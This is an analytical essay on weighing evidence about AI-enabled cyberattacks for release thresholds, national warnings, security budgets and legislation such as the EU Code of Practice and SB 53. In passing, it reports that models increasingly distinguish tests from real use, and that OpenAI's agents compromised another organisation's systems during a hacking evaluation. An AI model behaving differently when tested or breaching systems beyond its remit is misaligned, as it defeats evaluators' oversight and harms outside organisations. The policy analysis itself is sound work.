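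Other companies have taken different approaches. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate with the help of experts, but set no formal threshold for it. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a threshold where a model provides enough uplift in high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Of the three companies' definitions, Google's is the closest to the question that matters and the hardest to test. A hacking challenge can't show how much expected harm a model adds, so the company also has to estimate who would use the model and what damage they would do.

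A release decision should rest mostly on capability tests, with a randomised trial such as RAND's to check how much people can get out of the model. But companies shouldn't treat a good score on safety tests as conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

A company can also cause harm before it releases a model. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents compromised another organisation's systems during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. A threshold that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the compromise.

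### Issuing a national warning

A national agency needs to know whether more attackers are active, how often they attack and whether ordinary organisations can withstand them. Reports of attacks are the best evidence of the current situation, but they arrive late, so an agency that waits for a clear rise will warn people after many have become victims. Capability tests give earlier notice but don't show whether attackers will act. An agency therefore needs both, and should state which parts of its warning are based on reports and which on tests.

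NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), issued in June and signed by six senior officials, told business leaders to expect models that exceeded industry expectations, but it gave no test results, attack figures or probabilities. The officials may have had good intelligence that they could not publish, but readers had no way to judge whether they did.

The practical advice needed less evidence. The agencies urged companies to reduce their systems' exposure to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse their response to an attack. They acknowledged that these steps were "not new", and a company that had neglected them would have had good reason to start even without AI. The warning added a claim about urgency, so it most needed evidence about timing, which it lacked.

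In its response to Zero Energy on 1 December, the NCSC linked the test result to the open-weight lag and cautioned that the result was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that did not meet official security standards. KBY Technologies also reports the NCSC's view that such attacks would probably be detectable.

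A reader can trace most of that argument from the test to the warning, but the NCSC did not say what share of networks the models could break into, which is the number that would matter most. Its phrase "possible – perhaps likely" is not on the probability scale it uses in formal assessments. The test evidence was also narrow, because AISI had so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models too.

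Formal assessments draw on more evidence. The NCSC says its assessments combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. This breadth helps because no single source covers the whole attack chain. But the agency doesn't publish how it weighs the sources, so outsiders can check only the result. In Meehl's terms, it makes a clinical prediction, which combines evidence by judgment rather than by a fixed rule.

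A national agency usually does more harm by staying silent than by warning too early, because a warning is easy to issue and its basic advice is useful in any case. Early warnings lose this advantage if the agency calls every new model a turning point.

### Setting a security budget

An organisation can find out which of its own systems criminals could enter and what a break-in would cost, but it can't change how many criminals use AI. A penetration test of those systems and a record of past incidents and near misses are therefore better evidence for it than a national benchmark result. EPSS can rank the known flaws that remain after the test by how likely attackers are to exploit them.

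The threshold rule needs a change here, because a company may find more worthwhile measures than it can afford. It should then rank them by expected saving per dollar:

saving per dollar = probability of the loss × loss avoided / cost

The following figures are illustrative.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Probability of the loss | Loss avoided | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking an old internet-facing server offline | $20,000 | 5% | $2 million | $5 |
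| Monitoring the network at night | $150,000 | 6% | $5 million | $2 |
| Buying a specialised tool to detect AI-written malware | $100,000 | 1% | $5 million | $0.50 |

With $170,000 to spend, the company should remove the server and monitor the network at night. If AI doubles all three probabilities, the savings become $10, $4 and $1 per dollar spent, so the order stays the same and the malware tool just breaks even. A general rise in the threat is a reason to spend more, but it doesn't change what to buy first. Changing that order would take evidence that AI helps some kinds of attack more than others.

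Benchmarks and practitioners' findings are both useful for threat assessments. Zero Energy suggests that attackers may soon be able to combine small weaknesses that a company had judged harmless individually, so the estimated probability for an intruder who is already inside should rise more than the others. Practitioners who investigated the autumn's attacks found that the intruders had used forgotten access keys and unprotected systems. For most organisations, that makes finding and removing old systems more important than preparing for an unknown flaw.

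The NCSC's advice is consistent with this. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. Since the Zero Energy result, the agency has told organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It wants them to patch exposed systems "within hours (rather than days)", monitor them continuously, and take offline any system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor (KBY Technologies).

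These recommendations differ greatly in the effort and risk they involve. A small firm may be able to switch off an unused server in an afternoon, but patching within hours requires staff on call at night and risks breaking something that works. The NCSC gives the same advice to a wide range of organisations, so each has to estimate for itself how likely an attack is and how much it would lose. Neglecting a weakness does a power company far more harm than a wasted upgrade would, but the difference may be slight for a small shop with good backups.

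### Writing law

Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to serious harm. Law changes slowly, so it should rest as far as possible on facts that also change slowly, such as which organisations neglect their security and who pays when they do. Benchmarks are a poor fit for statutes because they can become outdated quickly. Cybench went from very hard to nearly saturated in less than two years, about half the time the AI Act took to apply to general-purpose models.

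The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires more kinds of evidence than any other text discussed here and does not name a benchmark. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists cyber offence as one of four systemic risks. Developers who sign must collect information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from incident data, forecasts or expert panels. They must also evaluate the model, for example with uplift studies or adversarial testing, and then estimate the probability and severity of harm.

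The code gives developers more freedom in how they combine this evidence. They may express the estimate in words instead of numbers, and they choose their own risk levels, which they must define in terms of the model's capabilities. A company could therefore gather all the evidence and still base its decision on capability alone. Developers must also estimate when a model will pass the highest risk level their models have reached so far. These forecasts could become a useful record if regulators compare them with what happens.

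California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, leaves even more to the companies. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and summarise the assessments when they release a new model, but the law does not specify which tests they must run. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

Under the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The 2025 espionage campaign would not have qualified, because people approved its key steps. A year of ordinary AI-assisted break-ins at $1 million each would not qualify either, however many there were. That is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but legislators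 will learn little from its incident reports about the attacks that most organisations face.

The National Academies' consultation of June 2026 was meant to inform such decisions, but it makes no formal recommendations and sets no threshold for action. It relies on published research and its authors' judgement. Its most useful conclusion for legislators is the expectation that limits on access to models or hardware will help only temporarily, because open-weight models and other routes will spread the same abilities. Long-term security will depend more on making systems resilient. Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes Nadya Bliss, one of the consultation's authors, who argues that security will keep losing out to new capabilities unless incentives change.

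Aguirre and colleagues recommend a different kind of law, one that would make developers report how much uplift their models provide. They also want AI companies and threat analysts to build a shared database that links misuse of AI to malicious activity. The uplift requirement would be expensive if it meant a new randomised trial for every model. The database is more worthwhile because it would produce the outcome data that every source of evidence currently lacks. Compulsory incident reports would help for the same reason. Legislators could require them before knowing how much AI has changed attacks, because the reports would be useful either way.

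### Who should do what

Companies and governments still need a way to combine evidence when no single source is enough. In one workable arrangement, practitioners report what they observe, and a fixed statistical rule, published in advance, combines the observations. Practitioners also identify factors that the rule leaves out. Officials may override the rule, but they must record why, and their decisions are scored later. This follows Meehl's finding that people are better at gathering information than at combining it, and it preserves his exception for decisive facts.

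Practitioners should report observations they can count. An incident responder could report how many break-ins they handled in a quarter, how many showed confirmed use of AI, and how long each intruder took to spread through the network. A red teamer could report which attacks an agent completed and how many of its findings were false. Neither would have to guess how much AI had changed the national threat.

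As an invented example, a national agency might raise its warning level whenever at least two of these statements are true:

- A closed model with its safeguards off takes over a professionally secured range in most runs, for less than $1,000 a run.
- An open-weight model can do the same.
- Incident responders have confirmed at least twice as many AI-assisted attacks as in the same quarter a year earlier.

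In early December 2026, Zero Energy satisfied the first condition. There was no public evidence that any open-weight model satisfied the second. Nobody outside government could check the third, because the NCSC had described a "marked rise" without giving figures. Applying the rule could not have produced an answer, but it would have identified the missing number.

An official might know something that the rule doesn't include, such as intelligence that a hostile state is about to attack the power grid. The official could replace the rule's probability after recording the reason, the new probability and the date by which the event is expected. For example, if the rule gives a 20% chance of a major attack within six months and the official raises it to 60%, the Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.64 for the rule and 0.16 for the official if the attack happens, and 0.04 and 0.36 if it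 doesn't. One case is too few to judge by, but a few dozen would show whether overruling the rule made forecasts better or worse, and which kinds of reason were worth accepting.

A fixed rule will often miss the next change in attackers' behaviour, so practitioners need a regular way to propose new factors. The agency could revise the rule every three months and test the old and new versions side by side. If it changed the rule whenever someone was worried, it would be back to relying on judgement.

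A more serious objection is that companies could manipulate their results if thresholds are published. A company that knows the cost limit is $1,000 might present its results so that a run appears to cost $1,100. An outside body such as AISI should therefore run the tests and keep some of its targets secret. Intelligence agencies can't publish everything they use in a rule, but they could still fix the rule in advance, keep the classified inputs private and let an independent reviewer check the scores.

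A successful warning may also look like a failure, because companies that fix their systems in response may prevent the break-ins an agency predicted. The NCSC dealt with this in its forecast to 2027 by making one judgement conditional. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable if defences lagged or stayed the same. An agency could also score forecasts of attempted attacks, because decoy systems can record attempts whether or not companies have patched their real networks.

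The hardest problem may be getting officials to take part, because a recorded error is more likely to damage a career than a vague warning is. Some officials would avoid making exceptions to the rule even when they had good reason, and others would choose probabilities near 50% to avoid a bad score. Agencies could reduce the pressure by publishing scores for a whole team over several years. They could also practise on questions that resolve every month, such as the number of breach reports in Japan. A national agency that made four exceptions a year would need five years to collect twenty results, whereas a team answering ten questions a month would have 120 results after one year.
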